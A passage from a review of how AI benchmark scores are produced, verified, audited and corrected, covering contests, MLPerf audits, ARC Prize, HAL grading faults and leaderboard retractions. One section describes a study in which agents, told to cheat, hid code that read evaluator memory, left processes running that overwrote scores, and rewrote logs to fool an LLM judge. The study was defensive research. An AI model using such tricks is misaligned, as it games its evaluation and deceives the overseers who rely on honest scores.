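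*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that contests should be the standard for evaluating generative AI. Its authors were on Kaggle's staff or did the work there, so they have an interest in that conclusion. They write that they were "deeply surprised" by how little overfitting Roelofs and colleagues had found, and they consider leaked test questions the greater danger for today's models.

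In some contests, the answers don't exist yet when participants submit. In CAFA 5, participants predicted the functions of proteins, and the organisers scored the predictions against later laboratory findings. The Konwinski Prize used programming problems collected after the deadline. Another option is an offline contest, where participants upload a program that runs on Kaggle's computers without internet access.

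These designs give strong protection against leaks, and everyone faces the same fresh questions at the same time. But a model released a month after the deadline can't get a comparable score, since the answers are no longer new. An offline contest also leaves out the leading commercial models unless their developers hand them over.

A drawback of secret tests is that outsiders can't inspect them. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) notes that without access to the tasks, it is harder to tell why a score changed. Wang and colleagues could find the early labels in the Temporal Graph Benchmark because its data and code were public. On a server with secret data, only the organisers could have found them. *LLM Olympiad* adds that secrecy doesn't stop developers from testing many versions privately and publishing only the best result.

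### Models behind a company's interface

Most commercial models can't be uploaded to a submission server, and organisers won't let the company run the test by itself. They therefore have to send the questions to the company's computers through its programming interface (API) and score the responses. The organisers keep the answers secret, but the company can read every question, and its staff or another model could work out most of the answers.

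The first model tested this way is fairly safe, because its training ended before the questions arrived. The company's next model is at risk if the questions end up in its training data. This could happen by accident, through stored records of customer use of the interface.

Companies can promise not to keep such records. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that these promises and contracts rest on trust and may not prevent an accidental leak. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate software through its screens, has a private part that contains sensitive screenshots. The organisers won't test a model on it unless the provider guarantees either not to keep the data or to restrict its use, and they publish only overall results. Outsiders can't easily check whether a provider has kept such a promise.

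*Double Blind Evals* proposes running the test inside a protected computing environment, where encryption and special hardware keep the questions hidden from the company and the model hidden from the evaluator. MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, has already tested encrypted medical imaging models in a similar environment on Google's cloud. The company behind a leading commercial model would still have to agree to put it in such an environment.

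## What is gained when organisers run the evaluation themselves?

A submission server with secret answers scores whatever a group uploads, but it doesn't check how the group produced it. To check that, organisers can inspect the group's records, run its program, or repeat the whole experiment. Repeating more of the work catches more errors but takes more time and computing.

### Four degrees of checking

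The easiest check is to inspect the *logs*, the files in which a program records what it did. MLCommons runs MLPerf, a family of benchmarks that mainly measure how fast computers train and run AI models. For one of these, MLPerf Endpoints, it has a program that checks whether completed and failed requests add up to the number issued. The program also recalculates the reported speeds from other figures in the log. On LeafTest, the first of these checks would have exposed the script that dropped 50 unanswered photographs, because 950 answers and no failures don't add up to 1,000.

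A consistent log can still be false. In *ReproBridge* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce results from published papers, and two people reviewed 818 of the outcomes and judged 39 invalid. In one case, the reports gave projected training times instead of measured ones, such as 206 seconds instead of 32.5, and the files had changed after the program finished.

Organisers who rerun the submitted program can catch an invented score, such as NewLeaf's 88.0%, and usually a lucky one, but not a fault in the program. They also have to decide how far their result may differ from the submitted one. In *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020), organisers install the submitted app on a device reset to its factory state and accept the submitted result if their own figures are within 5% of it. A rerun with that tolerance can't confirm that one phone is 3% faster than another.

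A stricter approach is to run every system in one program, with the same rules and scoring code. That would have stopped the NewLeaf group from allowing itself five guesses per photograph.

Organisers can find some errors only by retraining the method from scratch. Suppose the NewLeaf group had secretly trained on the 1,000 test photographs. Its logs would look normal, and the finished program would get the same high score on anyone's machine. The score would fall only if the organisers trained NewLeaf themselves on the 8,000 permitted photographs.

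| What organisers do | Errors it catches | Errors it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect logs | Dropped failures, inconsistent totals | Forged or wrongly recorded logs | Almost nothing if automated |
| Rerun submitted code | Invented scores, lucky runs | Faults in that code | Hours to days per system |
| Run all systems in one program | Differences in rules, settings and scoring | Faults in the common program | A full test of every system |
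| Retrain from scratch | Forbidden training data, a lucky training run | Faults in the training or scoring code | The full cost of training |

Retraining was practical in Parameter Golf because a training run took at most about 1.3 GPU-hours. Nobody outside the company that developed a leading commercial model can retrain it.

### Competitors as reviewers

MLPerf participants run the tests on their own machines because the benchmark measures those machines. For tests of trained models, they all use a program called LoadGen to send requests and time the responses. According to *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), LoadGen can also detect whether someone has modified its source code.

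Participants then review each other's submissions. For MLPerf's scientific computing benchmark, *MLPerf HPC* (2021) describes scripts that check the logs before people look at the code. Under MLCommons' general rules as of May 2024, every participant reviews at least one other submission. A reviewer who finds a violation files an objection that cites the offending lines of code and the rule they break. In the model schedule, participants file objections in the first week after the deadline, a committee decides on them in the second, the affected companies fix their code in the third, and the results come out in the fourth.

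If the committee can't agree, the participants vote. Each organisation has one vote, which it may use on its own submission. The rules call this a "balance of interests", a practical concession to having competitors on the committee. Rivals have the expertise and the motive to find each other's mistakes, but they have less reason to object to a trick they all use.

The committee can leave an agreed fault uncorrected until the next round if the fault changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the ranking. Its deliberations and decisions are confidential, so outsiders can't count how many wrong numbers the review has stopped.

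Some submissions also go through an audit. Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (October 2022) describes how an auditor connects to the participant's machine, compares its hardware and software with the submitted description, and reruns selected tests. By convention, a difference of more than 2% counts as material. The audit takes at least four hours and can last several days.

The auditor can also test for *caching*, which means looking up stored answers instead of computing them. For example, the auditor may ask the participant to remove a layer from the neural network. A system that computes its answers should then run at about the same speed but give bad ones. If the answers stay good, they probably didn't come from the network.

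Other benchmark organisations rely more on trust. SPEC, which publishes tests of computer processors, states in its rules for SPEC CPU 2026 that it assumes the tester is honest and that it has no independent auditing. It requires testers to describe everything that affects performance.

There is some evidence that MLPerf results are repeatable. In the April 2026 round, nine partner companies submitted results on AMD hardware, and The Decoder reports that their scores were within 4% of AMD's own. The partners have a commercial interest in AMD's products and may have used the same software, so this agreement doesn't rule out a shared fault.

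Review by competitors is also slow. MLCommons (2026) announced in March that MLPerf Endpoints would accept submissions at any time, starting in the second quarter, because two rounds a year couldn't keep up with new models and hardware. MLCommons is keeping the peer review and audits.

### Public and verified scores at ARC Prize

ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, runs commercial models itself. As of November 2026, it uses open-source test programs, with a settings file for each model that gives its name, reasoning level and token limit. It runs each configuration once and spends at most $10,000 on a run. It can't afford to test everything, so it chooses which models to run. A commercial provider's API has to bring in more than $10 million a month to qualify.

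Outside developers can ask ARC Prize to verify a program, but it accepts few requests. The full program has to be open source and start with one click from a Kaggle notebook. Staff read the code, swap in tasks the developers haven't seen, and run the program for up to 12 hours. ARC Prize reimburses up to $2,500 of the costs of a new verified high score.

The organisers also compare the program's scores on public and secret tasks. They accept a new score if the two are within 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2, or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives early results for ARC-AGI-1 that show why:

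| | Public tasks | Verified on secret tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's program | 42% | 43% |
| icecuber, winner of a 2020 contest | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |

On the public tasks, icecuber scores almost as high as Greenblatt's program, but its verified score is less than half of Greenblatt's. Neither of icecuber's scores is misreported, since they come from different tasks, and ARC Prize says the public ones are easier. However, Greenblatt's score didn't fall, so the difference in difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. icecuber may also have fitted the public tasks too closely. Under the current 10-point rule, it would fail and the other four would pass.

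The 3-point rule for ARC-AGI-2 is much harder to meet. Suppose each set had 100 tasks and a program solves half of such tasks on average. Chance alone would put its two scores more than 3 points apart over half the time. The rule could therefore exclude legitimate programs, especially since ARC Prize uses a single run.

Running the tests also gives the organisers power over who gets a score and when. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies whose models it tests, but its policy bars donors from influencing or delaying results. Staff with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about it. A panel of three academics reviews the policy but not individual results.

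### When the tested system attacks the test

In *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the organisers control almost the entire experiment. They give AI agents six engineering tasks, such as training a language model from scratch or building software that serves a model to many users. The agents work on the organisers' machines without internet access. When time runs out, the organisers' evaluation program calculates the scores, so the agents don't report their own results.

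In one task, the agent trains a model to write software. A trusted evaluator then loads the finished model and runs it on 173 programming tasks, using the same surrounding software for every agent's model. The agent never sees 100 of those tasks.

The language-model task includes a check against impossible scores like those in Parameter Golf. The main score measures how well the model predicts 4,007 secret documents. A model that is faulty or built to cheat could score well by reading each word before predicting it. So the evaluator also has the model write the final words of 500 passages, where there is no next word to read. If it gets none right, the submission fails.

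The evaluator still has to run code that an agent wrote, and that code could interfere with the evaluation. Zhou and colleagues studied this by instructing models to cheat. They began with Harbor, a widely used framework for testing agents, and listed 22 attacks that succeeded against it. In one, the agent hid code inside the function that generates text. When the evaluator called the function, the hidden code searched the evaluator's memory for the correct answers. In another, a hidden process kept running after the agent's time was up and overwrote the final score.

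They then added a language model to judge whether a submission was honest, and listed six attacks that still succeeded. Agents could rewrite their own logs or leave an innocent explanation in files that the judge would read.

Their replacement, Breakwater, stops every process the agent started and checks whether the agent has altered the installed programs. It runs submitted code in a separate area with limited privileges, blocks unauthorised calls to other models, and keeps a log that the agent can't edit. Breakwater stopped all 28 listed attacks, but its developers designed it after studying how such attacks work, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle attacks they hadn't thought of.

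The evaluation took about 350 graphics-card hours per agent, or about 4,000 in total for 11 agents. The time limits allow each agent 262 card-hours for its own work, so grading presumably takes up most of the rest.

Running the evaluation themselves doesn't guarantee that organisers get a strong baseline. Each agent's overall result is its average score relative to six human-built systems, which the organisers also ran. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 with Anthropic's Claude Code, got 1.25, where 1 means equal to the human systems. Its largest advantage was in *mid-training*, an intermediate stage of training a language model, where it scored 0.319 and the human-built system scored 0.175. If better tuning had raised that baseline to 0.25, the agent's overall result would have been 1.16. For pre-training, the organisers tried two human-built configurations and kept the better one. Their baseline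 for training the programming model was a published recipe that they adapted to different hardware and changed in two places, and the recipe's developers might have got better results from it.

### An agent that was graded half the time

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) provides the best evidence that central evaluators make mistakes too. Liu examined two carefully maintained leaderboards using only their organisers' published files, without running any agent. One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), whose shared software is meant to remove common errors from agent testing.

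HAL includes TAU-bench Airline, where an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models with each of two agent programs. *Tool-Calling* was written for this benchmark, while HAL's own *Generalist* handles many kinds of task. On the 41 tasks that involve the booking database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader could easily have concluded that being general-purpose makes agents perform much worse.

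The grader ran only when an *episode*, one attempt at a task, formally ended. This happened when the agent used certain tools, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer replied with a stop signal. The Generalist usually sent a closing message and exited, and the customer normally didn't reply with the signal. In those cases, the grader didn't run and HAL's software recorded a zero. The grader ran for 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

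Liu replayed the recorded actions and graded the missing episodes under TAU-bench's own rule. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the 13-point gap became a tie. These are the results for six of the nine models:

| Accuracy on 41 tasks | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded | Tool-Calling, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
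| GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, but by 3 points or less for five of them. With so few tasks, differences that small could be due to chance.

Most of the increase comes from tasks that only require looking something up. On these tasks, TAU-bench passes any episode that leaves the database unchanged, so an agent could pass by doing nothing. The corrected 0.43 is therefore fairer to compare with Tool-Calling's score, which benefited from the same rule, but it is not a good measure of skill. On tasks that require a change to a booking, the Generalist's accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. The 0.33 still includes 23 episodes that scored zero even though the agent made the right change.

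A customer whose booking is correct has received the service, even if ending the conversation properly is arguably part of the job. The published table also did not show that about half of the Generalist's episodes had never been graded.

### Double costs and borrowed actions

HAL also reports what each run cost, so that readers can weigh accuracy against price. Many model calls passed through two layers of code that each recorded the call, and HAL's software added both records to the total. The reported cost was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 is listed at $149.98 but cost $74.99.

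On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the reported cost was correct for all ten runs of one agent program but about double the true cost for most runs of the other two. Because the error was uneven, it distorted the comparison between agents and could have misled a reader looking for the cheapest one.

Liu also found actions in HAL's records that the agents had never taken. To work out what the database should look like, the grader carries out the reference solution in the same simulated environment, which then adds those steps to the agent's list of actions. These steps appear in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of these, the agent took no action, but the record contains the complete correct solution. This doesn't change the scores, but anyone who studies the records or trains a model on them is partly learning from the grader's steps.

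*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a second audit, checked nine HAL set-ups for leaks of test material. It confirmed that answers or other test material had entered the agent's software or prompts in four of them. HAL had already withdrawn a third agent program from one of the four, the airline benchmark, after finding test tasks among the program's worked examples. The audit doesn't establish that the leaks raised any scores.

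### Old results under new grading code

The other leaderboard belongs to τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench. It saves each agent's conversations and has a command to regrade them when the grading code changes. The organisers therefore don't have to rerun old models, but Liu found that regrading could also change the ranking.

The developers corrected the grader for a set of banking tasks and warned users that old and new scores weren't comparable. The correction was sound, but it reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 entries. Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

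A new release changed the pass criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The release notes listed the changes but did not warn that new scores might not be comparable with earlier ones. When Liu regraded 800 older conversations, 77 results changed, some from fail to pass and others from pass to fail. The models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

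The telecom tasks exposed a bug in the regrading command. Some agents had worked in *solo mode*, using the customer's tools as well as their own. The command detected this mode by looking for one agent name, but four files used a slightly different name. It rebuilt their test environment without the customer's tools, so every replayed action that needed those tools failed. The command printed warnings but carried on, and produced scores 59 to 82 points too low. One fell from 0.99 to 0.17. These scores come from Liu's own regrading, so they are not evidence of an error on the public leaderboard, but the same thing could happen to anyone who used the command.

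### The response, and four checks

Liu reported the HAL faults on 3 September 2026. On 7 October, a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and added notices to the leaderboard. The notices explain the double counting, describe the Generalist's scores as a lower bound, and tell users to remove the grader's actions from the records. The archived numbers had not changed, and as of 3 November the team had not recalculated the costs. The reports on TAU-bench and τ²-bench had received no reply by then.

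In the audit, Liu's first count of graded episodes missed 73 because the grader's actions were in the middle of the record instead of at the end. Liu published a correction in November.

Liu proposes several checks that need only a few lines of code each:

- Show what share of episodes the grader scored. An entry reading "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have warned readers immediately.
- Label every recorded action with its source: the agent, the simulated customer or the grader.
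- Fix the version of the grading code and task data, and print it with each score.
- After any regrading, publish a list of the scores that changed.

The leaderboard could print the ratio of the total cost of all records to the total cost without nested records. A ratio of exactly 2 would suggest double counting. The regrading command should stop when too many replayed actions fail, to catch faults like the one in the telecom tasks.

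These checks target errors that Liu had already found. They should catch the same errors elsewhere, but a new kind of error could still get past all of them. The share of graded episodes seems especially worth publishing because doing so takes no extra work and anyone can understand the figure.

### The same fault in every row

When authors test their own methods, they use different programs and make different mistakes. The resulting disagreement can be useful, as it was with the Qwen baselines, where conflicting scores for the same model led people to look for the cause. A central evaluator removes the differences between programs, which makes the rows easier to compare but also eliminates the second score that might have revealed an error.

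A fault in a shared grader can distort the ranking. This happened on HAL, where the common grader suited the way Tool-Calling ended its conversations but not the way the Generalist did. A system that behaves as the benchmark's developers expected has an advantage in their program. ARC Prize partly deals with this on ARC-AGI-3 by testing models both with a minimal standard set-up and with tools that the model's provider designed for long tasks. It labels the two results separately.

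Faults in the tasks also affect every row, and organisers won't correct them by rerunning every agent, even perfectly. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* used a language model to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged 25.7% as having a major defect, such as a wrong reference answer or missing software. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%. The 25.7% is uncertain because, on three benchmarks with lists of known defects, only 41% to 58% of the program's findings clearly matched one, though some of the others may have been real defects that nobody had listed.

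The most direct remedy is for someone else to recalculate a sample of the scores with separately written code. Liu could do this for HAL because its organisers had released the full records of each run. Organisers with a secret test can't release everything, but they can run the same program on public tasks and publish those results. ARC Prize does this for its first two tests, publishing the model's outputs, cost and score on each task. Outsiders can then look for faults in the program without seeing the secret tasks.

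## How are unverified scores marked, corrected and withdrawn?

Recalculating a score takes time and needs files that many developers never publish, so most scores won't be recalculated. A site that lists scores can still show who produced each one, and can flag or change an entry when someone finds a mistake.

### Badges on Hugging Face

Papers, model cards and evaluation sites often give different scores for the same model. *Community Evals* (2026) describes a system that Hugging Face launched in February 2026 to collect these scores in one place.

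Each model on the platform has a repository (a folder of files with a change history), which now stores the model's scores in small text files. An entry needs only the benchmark, the task and the score, but it can also include a date, a link to the source and notes on the set-up. The benchmark's page gathers the entries from all models into a leaderboard. Readers can look up when somebody added or changed a score, which was almost never possible on Papers with Code.

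Anyone can propose a score for anyone else's model by opening a pull request. The score appears on the model's page straight away, before the owner has responded. The system's documentation, Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, lists four badges:

| Badge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | The evaluation ran on Hugging Face's servers with Inspect AI, a standard testing program, and a digital token proves it |
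| Community | Somebody submitted the score in a request that is still open |
| Source | The entry links to logs or an outside source |
| Leaderboard | The entry links to the benchmark's page |

The community badge applies only while the request is open. Once the owner accepts the request, readers have to check the change history to see that the score came from an outsider.

The launch post slightly overstates what verified badges show when it claims they prove the results can be reproduced. The token makes it hard to invent or mistype a score, and a shared file specifies how to run the benchmark. But a fault in the scoring would affect a verified run too. In the documentation's example for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, OpenAI's o3-mini grades the answers, so the score also depends on how well it grades them. The documented rules also don't stop anyone from running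 a test several times and submitting the best result.

The system is weakest at handling disagreements. Suppose NewLeaf's page lists 87.4% and an outsider reruns the program and submits 83.0%. NewLeaf's developers can close the request, which removes the 83.0% and leaves only their own figure. The closed request probably stays among the model's discussions, but few people comparing models will look there. The rule has some justification, since a careless rerun can make a good model look bad, but it leaves the decision to the people a correction would hurt most.

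Hugging Face now lets a benchmark's maintainers hide a model from the leaderboard if they dispute its results. Models ranked below it move up, and the model's page stops showing its results for that benchmark. The maintainers can restore the model later, but readers may never learn of the dispute.

Other sites use "verified" differently. The EvalEval Coalition, a group working on how people report AI evaluations, gives a verified checkmark to scores that arrive through an organisation's own Hugging Face account, according to its guide *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. The checkmark confirms who sent the score, so a company could earn it for a self-reported score. LLM Stats, a site that ranks language models, labels a score "verified" when it has run the benchmark on its own hardware. According to its *How we measure AI* (2026), the site labels self-reported scores and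 never uses them as the headline figure. If a developer's score differs from its own, it shows both and explains the gap. Showing both is more useful to readers than removing one, provided the site does it consistently.

### One record for each run

The EvalEval Coalition also runs Every Eval Ever, a common format for evaluation results and a public database of them. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe a record with five parts:

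| Part | What it records |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the evaluation, whether they developed the model, and whether the score comes from a run or a document |
| Model | Its name and developer, and the service or software that ran it |
| Settings | Temperature, length limits and similar choices |
| Results | The score, the metric, whether lower is better, and the uncertainty |
| Individual answers (optional) | The prompt, output and score for each test item |

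By May 2026, the database had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. It doesn't decide between conflicting scores. For example, it lists LLaMA 65B at both 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU, because two groups used different evaluation programs. It treats both scores as valid and records which program produced each, so readers can see why they differ.

The record also shows when two metrics share a name. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. For Llama-2-7B, the same total error gives a perplexity of 5.47 if the program averages over tokens and 8.79 if it averages over words.

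Checking a model's individual answers can reveal errors that are not visible in its average score. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, and compared the new answers with the official ones. On one reasoning test, the official answers from a model called Pythia were empty and had scored zero. The rerun produced real answers, which scored low but not zero. A weak model could also score zero by answering badly, so the official average alone wouldn't have revealed the missing answers.

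The format can't supply details that nobody published. On average across the database's 31 source formats, only 23% of entries give the temperature and 27% name the service through which the evaluator accessed the model. Because some formats supply far more entries than others, the share of all entries that name the service is much lower, at 2%.

### How many scores has anyone cross-checked?

Hugging Face's public interface shows whether each leaderboard entry is verified, according to *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data*. Anyone could therefore calculate the share of verified entries, but nobody seems to have published it.

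The closest evidence is in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 102,000 results in the Every Eval Ever format. For 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. That party was often an independent evaluator, so 98.2% is not the share of unverified scores. The developer was the only source in 15.1% of cases on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. These shares would probably be higher in a collection with fewer leaderboards and more company announcements.

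When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The 181 cases also aren't a random sample, and people may be more likely to rerun a score they doubt.

Developers also give less detail than outsiders. In the 180 combinations for which Reuel and colleagues found scores from both, developers reported none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while outsiders reported 16.6% of them on average.

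An unverified score can still be right. Epoch AI compared developers' self-reported GPQA scores with its own runs, using the best model from each developer that it had a result for. Most of the scores agreed closely, so the 10-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems unusual.

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reaches a much less favourable conclusion about 500 Hugging Face models that classify the sentiment of a text, reporting that about 88% of their developers overstated performance in the model cards. Some of the difference may come from the test data, since a model can do worse on new examples without its original score being wrong. The two studies also cover very different developers, and few people will ever check a small sentiment classifier, whereas outsiders quickly test a leading company's flagship model.

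### Following one correction

Sun and colleagues published their re-evaluation of knowledge graph methods in November 2019. A correction like this has to appear in the original paper, on the aggregators and in the other tables that repeat the score.

A re-evaluation is a separate publication, so it doesn't change the paper it criticises. Only the original authors or their publisher can do that. Similarly, when the original authors repair a fault in their code, people who have copied it must add the repair to their own copies. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists 126 copies of the official repository for KBAT, the method from Nathani, Chauhan and colleagues (2019) whose code leaked test facts. The repository itself last changed in June 2021 and is now archived. Some forecasting groups have kept a known fault in their code on purpose.

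The re-evaluation's results were added to Papers with Code as new rows with names such as "ConvKB (Corrected)", which left the old rows unchanged. The corrected ConvKB row gives an MRR of 0.309, although the re-evaluation found 0.243. The same row lists a mean rank of 309, so the error probably came from entering the mean rank in the wrong field.

Later papers differ in which score they use. *A Retrieve-and-Read Framework for Knowledge Graph Link Prediction* (2022) lists the corrected 0.243 in its comparison table, but the caption attributes it to the original ConvKB paper, which had reported 0.396. *ConvD* (2023) still listed 0.396. The table also includes Hits@10, the share of questions where the right answer ranks in the top ten.

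| ConvKB on FB15k-237 | MRR | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.396 | 0.517 |
| Re-evaluation with random tie-breaking (2019) | 0.243 | 0.421 |
| Papers with Code, "ConvKB (Corrected)" | 0.309 | 0.421 |
| *A Retrieve-and-Read Framework* (2022) | 0.243 | 0.421 |
| *ConvD* (2023) | 0.396 | 0.517 |

*Modelling Multi-relations for Convolutional-based Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2022) shows how an old score can make a new method look worse. It compares its new method, ConvMR, with eight earlier ones on the same benchmark. The paper copied the best Hits@10 in that comparison, 59.3% for CapsE, from earlier work, although CapsE's MRR had dropped sharply in the re-evaluation three years before. ConvMR did not beat four of the eight methods on Hits@10, including CapsE and ConvKB.

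These papers show that the old scores stayed in use for years, but three examples are too few to establish how common this is. Copied numbers aren't linked to their sources, so a correction reaches a later table only if the people compiling that table happen to know about it.

### Retracted papers in the rest of science

The better figures on how long withdrawn results stay in use cover papers from all of science, not benchmark scores. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) drew 400 papers at random from 52,975 that had been retracted at least two years earlier. Of the 397 in the citation database OpenAlex, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction.

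One paper received 637 of the 2,210 late citations, while the median paper received one. Authors can also cite a retracted paper to criticise it. Gracia tried to measure how often this happened, but the method failed its quality check. Of the 24 citations the check confirmed, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted results. The retractions were easy to find, since OpenAlex marks 392 of the 397 papers as retracted.

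Gracia also looked for retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific texts for training language models, and estimated that it contains about 12,200 of them. For 115 of 145 checked papers (79%), nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Gracia says the study's main limitation is that an AI model, Claude, did nearly all the reading and judging.

Another of Gracia's experiments tested whether labels help. Five language models were given pairs of passages from EU law, one as first published and one as later corrected, and asked to choose the one that applies. They chose the corrected passage 53% of the time without labels, about as often as by guessing, and 93% of the time when each passage had a date and the correction was labelled. With the dates and labels, the four larger models almost always chose it. The labels made the task easy, but a model that finds both 0.396 and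 0.243 for ConvKB would need similar information to choose between them.

Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that AI systems that do research can't discount a retracted result if the text they retrieve doesn't mention the retraction. Chauhan proposes testing whether such systems take retractions into account.

### A conference track for refutations

A journal can attach a correction to a paper, or retract it even if its authors object. The largest machine learning conferences generally can't do either, according to *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025). These conferences have no editorial board that can remove an accepted paper, and leave withdrawal to its authors.

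Critics therefore often use blogs and social media, as Chandak and colleagues did for the low Qwen baselines. Another researcher found that a new training algorithm had been compared with a badly tuned baseline, but reported this only on Twitter, believing that the field wouldn't value a paper about it. Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although its second author has publicly said that the first author's results weren't reproducible. Readers have to piece that story together from scattered online comments.

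Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to review and publish critiques in a separate track. The original authors could respond during the review, and the conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it concerns. Researchers could also submit corrections to their own work.

One objection is that the main tracks already accept important critiques. A 2021 paper that questioned years of claimed progress in reinforcement learning won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to such work and that some have ties to the paper under criticism. They acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal.

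The track could also attract petty or hostile submissions, so the proposed rules would reject personal attacks and critiques of minor details. Refutations can themselves be wrong. One group claimed that a defence against manipulated images didn't work, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise the claim. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest extra rounds of discussion between reviewers and authors to catch such mistakes.

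The track would suit a re-evaluation like the one by Sun and colleagues, which changed the ranking of several prominent methods. A single mistyped baseline would probably be too minor for it, so conferences would still need a quick way to publish small corrections. A link on the original paper also doesn't help people who copy the score from a later table without opening that paper.

### Keeping the wrong score visible

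The organisers of a leaderboard can correct it without anyone else's permission. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) describe in *Mizan* how they did this on Iraq's national benchmark for language models, which tests both standard and Iraqi Arabic. Every published run gets a certificate with a digital fingerprint of the results. If someone alters the results later, the fingerprint no longer matches, but a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the evaluation was right.

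During a pilot with 27 systems, the leaderboard's charts showed that two published runs had scores near zero in one of the two languages. One model had scored worse than chance in one language but normally in the other, which suggested a technical failure. The organisers publicly retracted both runs and tested the models again. They revoked the certificates but didn't delete them, so anyone who looks one up sees that it is no longer valid. They later improved their evaluation program and reran every model. The sound results from before the rerun also stay on record, marked as superseded instead of retracted.

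This was an easy test of the policy because the errors were obvious, the organisers had made them, and no developer stood to lose a record. An error of three points wouldn't have stood out on a chart, and a company in first place might have contested the correction.

Every Eval Ever has similar rules. Nobody may edit an accepted record, because that could invalidate analyses that used it. A contributor corrects a mistake by adding a new record, and the old one gets a link to it. A retracted record stays in the database with a flag and a short explanation. If two parties can't agree, the maintainers keep the record and mark it as disputed. Batzner and colleagues present these rules as a proposal, since no dispute over the data had arisen when they wrote the paper.

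Keeping the old entry lets readers see what changed, which they often can't do when Hugging Face users close a request or hide a model. But it also means the wrong number can still be copied. An extraction program that records only the task, dataset, metric and score would drop the retraction flag. The "(Corrected)" label on ConvKB survived on Papers with Code because it was part of the method's name.
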